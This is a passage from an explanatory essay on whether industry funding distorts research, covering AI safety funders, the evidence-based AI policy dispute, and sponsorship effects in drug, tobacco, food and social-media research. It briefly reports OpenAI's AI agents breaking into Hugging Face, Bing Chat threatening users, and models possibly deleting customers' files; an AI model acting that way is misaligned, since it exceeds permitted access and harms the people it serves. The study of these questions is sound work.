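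The link from donors to safety groups is partly documented. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has long directed money for Good Ventures. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that it helped start the nonprofit Redwood Research and still funds it. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. However, Coefficient Giving is legally separate from Good Ventures, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that the Anthropic shares did not go to it. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from other donors that year. METR says it refuses money from AI companies, so "payroll" is misleading, although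 the companies let it use their models for free.

Personal ties are easier to establish. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is a first-hand account by someone who led a team studying the stakes of advanced AI at the grantmaker. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies.

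Erickson makes similar claims about donors, but his column needs checking. He discloses that Claude wrote nearly all of it. It says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first major funding round, but Anthropic announced in 2021 that Jaan Tallinn had led it.

The claim that any of these ties changes what evaluators find is an inference. No document Bass cites shows a donor asking for a gentler report. There is still an incentive, because a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would reduce a $7.7 billion holding by $77 million. The Next Web reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. Groups hoping for some of that money have a reason to want the listings to succeed.

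Bass's claim that alarm about AI helps Anthropic is weaker. Erickson's column cites a CNBC report that the company's listing documents will include public backlash against AI as a business risk. The investor Gavin Baker has complained that Amodei's warnings add to this hostility, which has contributed to opposition to new data centres.

### Replies to the accusation

Some concern about AI risk is older than the companies accused of exploiting it. Berger joined what is now Coefficient Giving more than a decade ago and, Smith reports, was a bit sceptical of its existing interest in AI risk. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so these donors are unlikely to have invented the danger to protect their shares, although owning the shares may affect their judgement now.

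An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company has been calling for regulation for several years. This counts against the suspicion that it started warning people to attract investors before its listing. It is weaker evidence against Sacks's argument, since a company that wanted a barrier to entry would also ask for regulation year after year. The exemptions for small firms are stronger evidence against his argument.

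Many of the accusers have commercial interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, including statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. That does not make him wrong, but anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its finances should discount his accusations as well. Sacks has also conceded that ideology, rather than a wish to shut out competitors, might explain Anthropic's position.

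## The case that company research is needed and capture must be proved

Even if every accusation against the AI companies were true, governments would still need to know what the companies' models can do, and much of that knowledge exists only inside the companies. A third position starts from this problem. It holds that developers have access and skills that nobody else has, and that ties to companies can improve academic research. It also holds that a company's involvement in a study does not by itself show distortion, so anyone who alleges capture has to prove it. These claims come mostly from different people, and some of the evidence for them comes from critics of the industry.

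### Access and skills

Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, sampled 100 papers at random from the 2022 meeting of EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology. Of these, 87 used at least one pre-trained model, one already trained on a large body of text, and companies had made nearly all such models. Few universities could afford to replace them. Aitken and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model of a size already modest by 2023 would cost well over $1.3 million, and they report that companies' share of large AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

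The same sample gives less support to the claim about skills. The papers claimed 73 new best scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. All-academic teams made 36 of these claims, and teams with at least one company author made 33. University researchers can evidently do competitive work once they have a model to build on. This matters for policy because a company can grant access, or a law can require it, much faster than a country can train new experts. Outsiders could do much of the work on unreleased models and usage records if developers gave them access.

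### What company money does for universities

Gulbrandsen and Smeby (2005), in *Industry funding and university professors' research performance*, found that professors in Norway with industry funding published more than colleagues without it. According to Aitken and colleagues' summary of the study, the funding also let professors take up more novel and interesting topics. Hottenrott and Thorwarth (2010), in *Industry Funding of University Research and Scientific Productivity*, found that industry funding improved professors' applied research, as measured by patent citations, but warned that growing reliance on it might lead professors to publish less.

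In 2006 the philosopher Torsten Wilholt addressed a different worry, that research aimed at a product yields poorer knowledge than research aimed at understanding. Industrial research often produces design rules, which tell engineers how to get a result they want, for example how large a vent a heater needs in a room of a given size. According to Aitken and colleagues, Wilholt argued that such knowledge need not be worse than theoretical knowledge. That seems right for vents, since a false rule would soon produce heaters that don't work. But the argument concerns only the quality of the knowledge, and even good knowledge does not help a regulator who never sees it. Wilholt did not think industry research was free of bias, and in 2009 he described "preference bias", in which a result unduly reflects what the researchers hoped to find.

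In *What, Me Worry?*, Holman (2021) compares two groups of scholars who study company funding but hardly ever read each other's work. Researchers in science policy, mostly economists and business professors, generally approve of such funding, while almost all philosophers of science find it harmful. He checked a review article from each field, both with more than 100 references, and found no source in common.

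The policy researchers' results are more mixed than their conclusions. Working with companies tends to increase how many papers an academic publishes and the rank of the journals they appear in. But one study found that output fell once companies were involved in more than 30–40% of an academic's projects. In other studies, researchers with industry funding were twice as likely to refuse requests for data or materials. Holman also reports that academics who work with companies tend to be prolific, so the money may not explain all of their extra papers.

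His main objection is that counting papers does not show whether they are right. An early trial of the COVID-19 treatment remdesivir had mostly government funding, but employees of the drug's manufacturer, Gilead, joined discussions about the trial's design. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial, other papers cited it more than 500 times within three months, and doctors around the world changed their practice. By the measures of science policy, the trial was a great success. Whether it was good science depends on other questions, such as whether the researchers were right to stop it early and change its main outcome measure partway through. The tobacco industry's research council, with its nearly 2,600 papers, would also have scored well on output.

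### Incentives and the burden of proof

Holman thinks the philosophers have a distorted picture too, because they start from cases in which a company has already done harm. One is the painkiller Vioxx. Its maker, Merck, publicly maintained that it was safe, although several of the company's own researchers had raised concerns years before it was withdrawn. Many such cases come from research for regulators, where a bad result can stop a company from selling a product. Elsewhere a company may need the truth, as when an oil company pays for geology to find oil or a drug company is deciding which compound to develop.

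AI developers have both kinds of incentive. A developer that tests whether a new training method improves a model's programming loses money if it gets the answer wrong. An evaluation that could delay a release is more like Merck's safety studies. Some tests fall in between, such as checking whether a model deletes customers' files, where the developer has good reason to find out but less reason to publish the answer. Company involvement is therefore weak evidence of distortion in AI research as a whole, but stronger evidence where an unwelcome result would cost the company sales.

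Mohamed Abdalla, who co-wrote "The Grey Hoodie Project", also worked with Aitken and colleagues on the study that sampled EMNLP papers. They state that their figures on company involvement do not prove capture. They consider it exceedingly difficult to tell capture from useful collaboration without either evidence of intent, which often comes out only through litigation, or some way to know how the field would have developed without the companies. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has also proposed a demanding standard of proof for capture.

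Requiring proof of capture protects people from accusations based on a single grant or internship, but it also favours whoever holds the documents. If critics of the tobacco industry had needed internal files to prove intent, they could not have made their case until the 1990s.

### White hat bias

Researchers without company money also have preferences. *White Hat Bias* (Cope and Allison, 2009) uses that name for slanting research findings in favour of a cause that seems righteous. It examines two studies of sugary drinks and body weight. Each had some results that were statistically significant and others that were not, so later authors could choose which to cite.

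The economist Jayson Lusk quotes their figures in *Do Scientists Mislead?*

| How later papers described the results | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated the evidence that cutting down on sugary drinks reduces obesity | 84.3% | 66.7% |
| Understated that evidence | 3.5% | 0% |
| Described the overall findings accurately | 12.7% | 33% |

Nearly all of these mistakes went one way, but careless authors would have made them in both directions. Cope and Allison found a similar slant in papers on whether breastfeeding protects children from obesity. They measured how scientists described other people's results, which does not show that the same scientists slanted their own experiments.

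The soft-drink industry welcomed the paper, and the American Beverage Association publicised its figures in *Top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage and breastfeeding articles*. Allison had also received money from food and drink companies. Neither fact makes the counts wrong. But a company can also use the paper to dismiss independent research altogether, though the counts don't justify doing so.

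In *Are All Conflicts Alike?*, Litman, Gortmaker and colleagues tried to find out whether industry bias or white hat bias was greater. They examined 133 articles on sugary drinks from 2001 to 2013, when scientists moved from uncertainty to broad agreement that the drinks are harmful. Harmful effects appeared in 82% of the independent studies and 7% of the industry-funded ones. If white hat bias had been the main problem, scientists should have ended up closer to the industry-funded results, but they ended up closer to the independent ones. The test is imperfect, because the experts who formed the consensus may have shared the white hat bias. Still, Litman and colleagues have a fair case that journals are wrong to treat financial and personal conflicts as equivalent.

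*The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research* applies the idea of white hat bias to strong opinions about ultra-processed food, and argues that bias in studies without industry ties goes unnoticed. The idea could apply equally to a researcher who is convinced that AI will be disastrous and cites only the alarming results. White hat bias gives regulators a reason to check independent studies too, but it is a poor defence of company research, because two biases cancel out only if they happen to be equal and opposite. A company can also fund many studies towards one end and withhold the results it dislikes, which few individual researchers could do, though a wealthy foundation with a cause might.

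### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Some people also want proof of the dangers before governments act on them. During the fight over California's SB 1047, the newsletter Transformer reported a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based policy" from academics, executives and politicians. Many of them opposed the bill and implied that it lacked evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

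The most prominent academic call for strong evidence came in September 2024. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because a major law might otherwise do more harm than good. The paper called for researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible. If a chatbot tells a would-be poisoner only what he could have found with a search engine, its marginal risk is small, even if the answer looks alarming.

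For the meantime, they suggested transparency requirements for advanced models, possibly a registry of them, and a system for reporting harm after release. They also wanted a blueprint that matched policies to future conditions in advance, so that people who disagree about what AI will do could still agree on how to respond. But they never defined "highly committal", and much of the later dispute depends on what the term covers. A ban on releasing a model clearly qualifies, but a duty to report its test results may not.

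In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that the available evidence is biased, so a high standard will lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to insult a demographic group, but subtler prejudices remain in the words it associates with different people. A disaster may also have no precedent. Engineers took false comfort from the space shuttle Challenger's nine flights without disaster before it exploded in 1986.

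A high standard of proof also rewards a company for withholding evidence, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue about social media. The heater company could avoid a rule by never running a test in a cold room. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers already routinely advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because a plaintiff's lawyer may find the document.

This objection gives a government reason to be less reassured by a lack of evidence of danger when nobody outside the company has been able to look for it. It does not establish that any particular danger exists, because a company may publish nothing whether or not it has something to hide.

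Casper and colleagues also object to how the 2024 article presented its authors. Five of the seventeen, Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang, had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Databricks and Together AI. The article originally listed only universities and research institutes as affiliations. In October 2024 the authors added a disclaimer that several of them had other affiliations, without naming the companies, and that the article gave only their personal views.

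In July 2025, an enlarged group published a revised article in *Science*, the nearest thing to a reply. Its acknowledgements listed the companies of Li, Stoica and Liang, along with ties that the critics had not mentioned, such as Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta. Readers should have had this information in 2024. But the ties do not show that the advice was slanted, and the article's registry and reporting duties would have applied to some of the companies involved.

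The *Science* article also moved towards the critics on substance. It dropped the demand for a high evidentiary standard, cited the critics' paper, and acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited calls for evidence. It also said that policy should help produce evidence faster, and recommended incentives for testing before release, public disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers, whose work many developers' terms of service now discourage.

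Casper and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement to put nutrition labels on food. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registration and reporting produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen policy goals for process rules.

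Both sides would therefore support a law that made developers report evaluation results and serious incidents, but they disagree about which developers it should cover. Existing policies set thresholds based on how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Bommasani and colleagues saw no solid evidence for these thresholds and wanted more rigorous studies first. Casper and colleagues would use such thresholds now, because at worst a process rule makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is probably true of a short registration form, but an outside audit costs more, and a government may come to rely on reports it cannot check.

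### Five questions that divide the positions

The three positions part on five questions of fact:

1. **Does the sponsor change what is found and published?** If sponsored studies favour the sponsor only because companies fund different products or better trials, much of the first position's case falls away.
2. **Can sound studies mislead when a company chooses which ones to fund?** The third position tends to judge research one study at a time, whereas the tobacco council's grants suggest that the choice of topics can do harm even when every study is good.
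3. **Have companies changed what AI researchers study?** Dependence on company models is well documented, but critics also need to show that it moved researchers away from questions they would otherwise have asked.
4. **Can regulators check what AI developers report about their own systems?** The case for relying on developers' knowledge is much better if someone else can verify it.
5. **Does company evidence change the rules that governments adopt?** The first two positions both say it does, but one expects rules that are too weak and the other often expects rules that keep out competitors.

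## Does the sponsor change what is found and published?

Most research on the funding effect concerns drug companies. It shows fairly consistently that trials sponsored by a drug's manufacturer favour the drug more often than other trials do, but the reason is harder to establish. Companies may simply sponsor better drugs, in which case officials who rely on published trials have little to worry about. But if companies design easier tests or leave unfavourable results unpublished, those officials will think the drugs are better than they are.

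### How to measure a funding effect

Researchers have published hundreds of studies of the effect of sponsorship since the mid-1990s. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a typical method, which is to collect trials of a class of drugs, sort them by declared funding source, and compare the outcomes.

In an invented example, heater companies fund 100 studies of gas heaters, and another 100 are independent. Eighty of the company-funded studies conclude that the heater is safe, as do 60 of the independent ones. Dividing 80% by 60% gives a ratio of 1.33, so a company-funded study is a third more likely to reach the favourable conclusion. But the companies may have tested different heaters, which could explain the difference.

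| Heaters tested | Company-funded studies that found them safe | Independent studies that found them safe |
|---|---|---|
| New | 72 of 80 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Old | 8 of 20 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| All | 80 of 100 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The ratio is 1 for both new and old heaters. The company-funded studies have better overall results only because they tested more new heaters, and nobody distorted a result. If the companies had instead found 14 of their 20 old heaters safe (70%, against 40% in the independent studies), the age of the heaters could not explain the gap.

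A convincing comparison therefore has to test the same product and keep the tests as similar as possible. It also has to account for unpublished studies, which the table leaves out.

### What the comparisons show

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical research organisation Cochrane, pooled evidence from 75 papers on drugs and medical devices that together compared more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Both intervals lie above 1, the value that would mean no difference, so chance is a poor explanation for either figure.

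Conclusions also agreed with results less often in sponsored trials than in other trials, with a ratio of 0.83. Some of the slant therefore seems to enter when researchers describe their findings. A reader can correct for this by ignoring the conclusion and reading the results, but a busy official may read only the conclusion.

Cochrane's evidence on harm is much thinner. Sponsored trials were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on side effects, but this estimate came from only four papers. The interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true ratio could be below 1, which would mean sponsored trials were less likely to report such results. The review's previous edition seemed more certain, though its estimate rested on only three papers. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* (Seehusen and Koren, 2013), which summarised that edition for family doctors, gave a ratio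 of 1.87 for harm, with an interval from 1.54 to 2.27. The uncertainty in the updated estimate is a serious gap when applying the medical evidence to AI, because the evaluations that matter most to AI regulators are about danger.

Food research shows a similar pattern. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study. Thirty-five of the publications reported experiments, in which researchers gave people a drink and measured what happened. None of the 16 experiments funded solely by industry had an unfavourable outcome, compared with 7 of the other 19. If the seven unfavourable outcomes were distributed at random among the 35 experiments,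 the chance that none would be in the industry-funded group is less than 1%. However, the comparison does not account for differences between the drinks. Milk, juice and soda may have different effects, and their makers may not have funded equal numbers of experiments.

Review articles give authors more freedom than experiments do, because authors choose which studies to include and how much weight to give each. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an analysis in which Maira Bes-Rastrollo and others found that review authors with soda industry funding were much more likely to report no clear link between sugar and obesity. The largest effect of this kind comes from tobacco research, where Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found in 1998 that the odds of a review calling second-hand smoke harmless were about 90 times as high when its authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

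Comparing odds can make a difference sound bigger than it is. If 10% of independent reviews called second-hand smoke harmless, odds 90 times as high would mean that about 91% of industry-linked reviews did, which is about nine times the share. That difference is still enormous, but it doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, since the industry could have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger.

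Surgery may be an exception to the pattern. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies from various surgical fields. Five found a link between industry sponsorship and positive outcomes, and six did not. Only two had searched for trials systematically, and neither found a link. Evidence from drug research therefore doesn't establish that the funding effect is the same for other products, including AI models.

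### The same drugs with different sponsors

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) comes closest to holding the product constant. It compares trials of the same two drugs funded by different companies. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded trials comparing it with Prozac, made by its competitor Eli Lilly. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. All 17 trials assigned patients at random, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug.

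Oostrom extended this comparison to trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics going back to 1969. On average, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial than when it was tested against the same competitor without the manufacturer's involvement. The manufacturer's involvement also increased a drug's chance of being the most effective in the trial by 28 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 39%.

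The choice of drugs can't explain these figures. Oostrom found that companies tend to sponsor more effective drugs than governments and universities do, and to test them against weaker competitors. A simple count of favourable trials mixes these choices with any bias, as in the invented heater table. Her method accounts for these choices, and a large effect remains. The effect was larger still, at 83%, when she compared only trials in which both sides had industry money, which fits, because a rival sponsor, unlike a university, has a reason to make the drug look bad.

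Oostrom then looked for the cause of the sponsorship effect. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair of drugs were similar in dose, length, number of patients and severity of illness, and adjusting for these features hardly changed the effect. Publication mattered far more. How well a drug did was strongly linked to whether a sponsored trial was published, but only weakly linked for trials without a sponsor's interest. Adding unpublished trials to the analysis removed most of the sponsorship effect. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients, which makes it harder to hide a trial.

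This part of the argument is less secure than the headline figure, because nobody has a full set of the unpublished trials. Oostrom had results for only 23% of the 163 antidepressant trials that were registered between 2006 and 2010 and fitted her criteria. She estimated the influence of the missing trials from 77 unpublished trials whose results had come out, and these may differ from trials whose results never did. She also could not observe everything about a trial's design, such as how willing the patients were to keep taking their pills.

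Oostrom suggests that study design may matter less for psychiatric drugs than for other products, because it is hard to know in advance which conditions will favour a particular antidepressant. A company that knows its product better could do more to choose a design that favours it. An AI developer can run a test many times in private, see which version its model does well on, and then decide which to report.

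### Why good methods are not enough

A sponsored trial can be biased and still pass the standard quality checks that reviewers of medical research use. These include whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment, and how many patients dropped out. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other trials on most of these checks, but sponsored trials did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of the treatment, with a ratio of 1.25. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* likewise reports no consistent association between industry sponsorship and the quality of studies' methods.

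Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, explain how a well-run study can still favour its sponsor. The sponsor can influence how researchers frame the question, how they conduct the study in practice, and whether they report it fully. Checking for random assignment will not detect any of these influences.

Oostrom gives the example of St John's wort, a herbal remedy. In 1996 an analysis without company sponsorship concluded that it worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial and reported in 2001 that the herb did not work for major depression. Both findings could be correct. A critic pointed out that the patients in the Pfizer-backed trial were seriously depressed, and that even advocates of the herb did not claim it helped such people. A report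 saying only that "St John's wort failed" would therefore not have told people with mild depression whether it could help them. Pfizer's researchers also criticized the earlier work, saying among other things that it compared the herb with inadequate doses of antidepressants.

Quality checks are still worth making, because industry-supported work does not always pass them. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* examined papers that pool the results of many trials. The industry-supported papers were of lower quality on average, and most left out details that readers need to judge the included trials. The study found that 40% of the industry-supported papers recommended the new drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

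When a study passes a quality check, a regulator learns that the researchers probably did what they reported, but not whether they asked the right question or how many other studies the sponsor ran.

### Design bias

Design bias is a slant that comes from choices about how to run a study, including what to measure, in whom, for how long, and what counts as a positive result. Researchers may report each choice openly and still get the answer they hoped for.

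The tobacco industry used a definition to shape a study's findings. In 1994 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed extensive restrictions on workplace smoking, assuming that workers breathed at least as much second-hand smoke on the job as at home. The industry responded with the 16 Cities Study, in which more than 1,500 non-smokers carried air samplers for 24 hours. The study concluded that exposure was two to four times greater at home than at work.

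*The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* (Barnes, Hammond and Glantz, 2006) re-examined the study's data alongside internal industry documents. The study's "smoking workplaces" included places that allowed smoking only in designated areas and places where participants had seen nobody smoke, which greatly lowered the average workplace exposure to smoke. After accounting for where people actually smoked, Barnes and colleagues found that smoke-free workplaces would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers and almost eliminate it for most others. Scientists at RJ Reynolds had designed the 16 Cities Study, and the company's staff did all the fieldwork and laboratory analysis. The paper published in 1996 did not disclose the full extent of the company's involvement.

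No one had to falsify a measurement to produce the misleading average. Roger Jenkins, the chemist who presented the results to OSHA, had left out the participants' diaries of how many cigarettes people smoked near them. At a 1995 hearing, he defended the omission by saying that the diaries were self-reported and that he doubted their value. Self-reports can be unreliable, but a later analysis for the industry's own research centre found that the diary counts were associated with the amount of smoke the samplers had measured. Jenkins also replied to his critics in a letter, and Barnes, Glantz and Hammond answered in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke* (2007) that he had not disputed their central findings.

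Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that Meta's research shows a subtler form of design bias, in its tests for statistical significance. Researchers judge whether a result could be a fluke by its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. In a 2010 paper on Facebook's benefits for well-being, company researchers used a looser cut-off of 0.1, while work that credited Facebook with raising voter turnout used the conventional 0.05.

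Studies of possible harm during the 2020 US election were stricter, because Meta's researchers and outside academics adjusted their p-values for the number of outcomes they tested. If someone runs 20 independent tests and there is no real effect in any of them, the chance that at least one unadjusted p-value will fall below 0.05 is about 64%. One study found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had stopped using Facebook. The p-value was 0.015, which is significant by the usual standard. After the adjustment it was 0.076, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. Even the adjusted figure would have passed under the rule used for well-being in 2010.

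This does not show that anyone chose a rule to protect the company. The two papers are 14 years apart, and social scientists became stricter about statistics in the meantime. The election researchers had also registered their plans in advance, which they cited as assurance that they hadn't hidden any results. They were right to adjust for many tests, and the looser rule used in 2010 is the one that needs justifying. But someone who looks only at whether each result was "significant" will get a better impression of Facebook than if both papers had used the same standard.

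Other design choices are harder for a reader to correct for. Many experiments on social media ask people to stop using a platform for a few weeks, but depression or political extremism might build up over years and would not vanish in a month. To test whether notes written by users could slow the spread of misleading posts, Twitter's researchers measured the drop in engagement after a note appeared, by which time most of the sharing had already happened. During the 2020 election project, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content and did not disclose them, even to the journals' reviewers, until after publication. The measures may have been sensible precautions for a tense election, but they meant that the researchers were studying a version of Facebook with less harmful content than usual.

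### Results that stay inside the company

A company can also influence the evidence without changing its methods, by choosing which results to release. Bak-Coleman and colleagues list published Meta research that links Facebook to longer life, recovery from grief, greater well-being and higher voter turnout. They accept that each finding may be true, but object that the published findings are incomplete and that outsiders cannot tell what is missing.

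Bak-Coleman and colleagues' best example is a 2023 paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts. The bans came during a surge of hate speech around the protests of 2020. Hate speech on other platforms rose and fell over the same period, so it might have declined on Facebook without the bans. Facebook had presumably tried other remedies, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published company research on one that failed. If a company tries 20 useless remedies and tests each at the 0.05 level, it should expect one to look like a success. Publishing only that result would be misleading even if every number in the paper were right.

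The tobacco industry went further and had lawyers control the flow of results. Bero describes how lawyers at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson screened scientific reports from affiliated firms so that legal privilege would keep the reports out of court. In 1986 one of the company's lawyers advised that its parent should "cease producing information" abroad that could help people suing it. A contract that protects a researcher's independence may not solve the problem. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* examines a tobacco-funded review. It rejects the defence that academics who take such money keep the right to publish and the final say over the text, on the grounds that the industry works to get favourable messages into print.

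Exxon is the best-known case outside tobacco. In the late 1970s, its scientists began projecting carbon emissions and global temperatures, and their projections later proved remarkably accurate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues count Exxon among the companies that chose not to disclose such findings, and blame this for decades of delay. The length of that delay is hard to establish, because climate scientists elsewhere were able to gather their own evidence, and governments were often slow to act on that too.

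Outsiders have no such alternative with Meta, which holds the records of what its users see. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research that included evidence that Instagram harmed teenagers' mental health. Meta's researchers also found that posts related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The figures don't show whether the posts or the problems came first, since unhappy teenagers may seek out such posts. But the result gives Meta good reason to run the next study, and nobody else has the data for it. In an ongoing project with the Center for Open Science, Meta is giving four academic teams data about teenage users, but the teams aren't allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw.

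The four employees who went to Congress in 2025 made a more serious accusation, that Meta had deleted and edited evidence of harm to children. Their documents showed staff worrying as early as 2017 that children were lying about their age to use virtual reality products. Meta replied that any deletions protected minors' privacy, so the dispute is partly about motive. Privacy is a real reason to delete a child's personal details, but a weaker reason to delete a researcher's finding that children were at risk, which Meta could have recorded without naming anyone. Only someone who could compare the original and edited versions could settle which of these Meta removed.

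Companies that build AI have the same control over their employees' work. Scientists in the technology industry generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need the company's approval to publish. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper, but the paper still came out in March 2021. A company could more easily stop a finding based on its private records, because a dismissed employee could not take the records or repeat the analysis elsewhere. Such disputes may also lead colleagues to choose topics less likely to put their own jobs at risk, which could matter more than the fate of any one paper.

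### What a fair test for AI would need

Cases like Gebru's show that a company objected to a paper, but not how often developers' findings differ from independent ones, or by how much. To measure that, someone would have to compare developer and independent results on the same question, much as Oostrom did with drugs.

The comparison would have to use the same version of a model, since developers update their models often. The testers would also need the same access, including the same tools, number of attempts and safety filters. Otherwise a developer's score might differ from a university's only because the university had a weaker version of the model. Rival developers could supply useful data, as Wyeth and Eli Lilly did. If two companies each publish scores for their own model and the other's on the same benchmark, researchers can check whether each model scores higher when its own developer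 tests it.

Developers may also simply be better at getting good performance out of their own models. One way to separate skill from self-interest is to compare tests of useful abilities with tests of dangerous ones. Suppose independent testers get a model to solve 60% of a set of programming problems and 30% of a set of tasks involved in making a weapon. A developer that is merely more skilled might reach 70% and 40%, while one that wants to look good might report 70% and 20%, perhaps because it put less effort into the weapons test.

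This assumes that a low score on dangerous tasks suits the developer. People who share David Sacks's view of Anthropic would expect the reverse, because they think alarming results help a leading company get rules that burden its rivals. So before seeing any scores, researchers would have to record which result they think each developer would prefer. They would also need a list of every evaluation the developer started, including unpublished ones. Most of the sponsorship effect in Oostrom's trials came from trials going unpublished, and a comparison limited to published system cards would miss that.

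## Can sound studies mislead when a company chooses which ones to fund?

A company can influence the evidence even if it publishes every study it pays for and every study is honest and well designed, because it chooses which scientists to pay and can choose which of other people's results to show to officials. Philosophers of science have built computer models of both choices, in which honest scientists can settle on the wrong answer, and so can an official who sees only genuine results. Evidence from medicine and food suggests that companies do make such choices, but it is less clear how far these choices have shifted whole fields of research.

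### Funding scientists who already agree

The standard example is a class of heart drugs. Irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, are common after a heart attack and often come before an early death. Hampton (2015), in *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias*, describes how doctors in the 1970s found that the anaesthetic lidocaine suppressed arrhythmias. It seemed obvious that such drugs would save lives.

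Researchers disagreed about how to test this. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years and was expensive. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle used a method that took only days or weeks, counting arrhythmias instead. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how drug companies funded researchers who used the quick method. When Winkle noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, and the companies arranged for him to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs. One speaker there argued that measuring cardiac deaths was "unreasonably expensive". In 1989 a large trial that did count deaths found that the drugs increased them. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed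 tens of thousands of people and possibly hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth had recommended the same methods before he worked with the companies, so their money did not change his mind. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers whose methods or views already suit it and does not ask them to change anything.

To check whether selection alone could mislead a field, they simulated 20 scientists whose judgement money cannot affect. The scientists compare a drug that works 45% of the time with no treatment, which works 50% of the time. The simulation repeats three steps:

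1. Each scientist tests whichever option they currently think is better. Some can run more trials than others.
2. They update their beliefs from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. Occasionally a scientist leaves and a newcomer arrives, who learns the methods of someone already there. Scientists who run more trials are more likely to train the newcomer.

The scientists use different methods, and some methods make the drug look better than it is, as counting arrhythmias did. The company funds only scientists whose methods overstate the drug's benefit by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. These scientists can then run more trials, so they have more influence on their colleagues and train more successors.

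The more funding the company gave, the less likely the scientists were to settle on the better option. The company had no influence if everyone used the same method, because it had no basis for choosing whom to fund. But a wide range of methods lowered the group's accuracy even without a company, since some methods favoured the drug by chance, and the company's funding lowered it further.

When Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that funded the most productive scientists, the results got worse, because company grants had made the scientists the company favoured more productive. The results were much better when the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity. A real agency could do this only if it knew which trials companies had funded.

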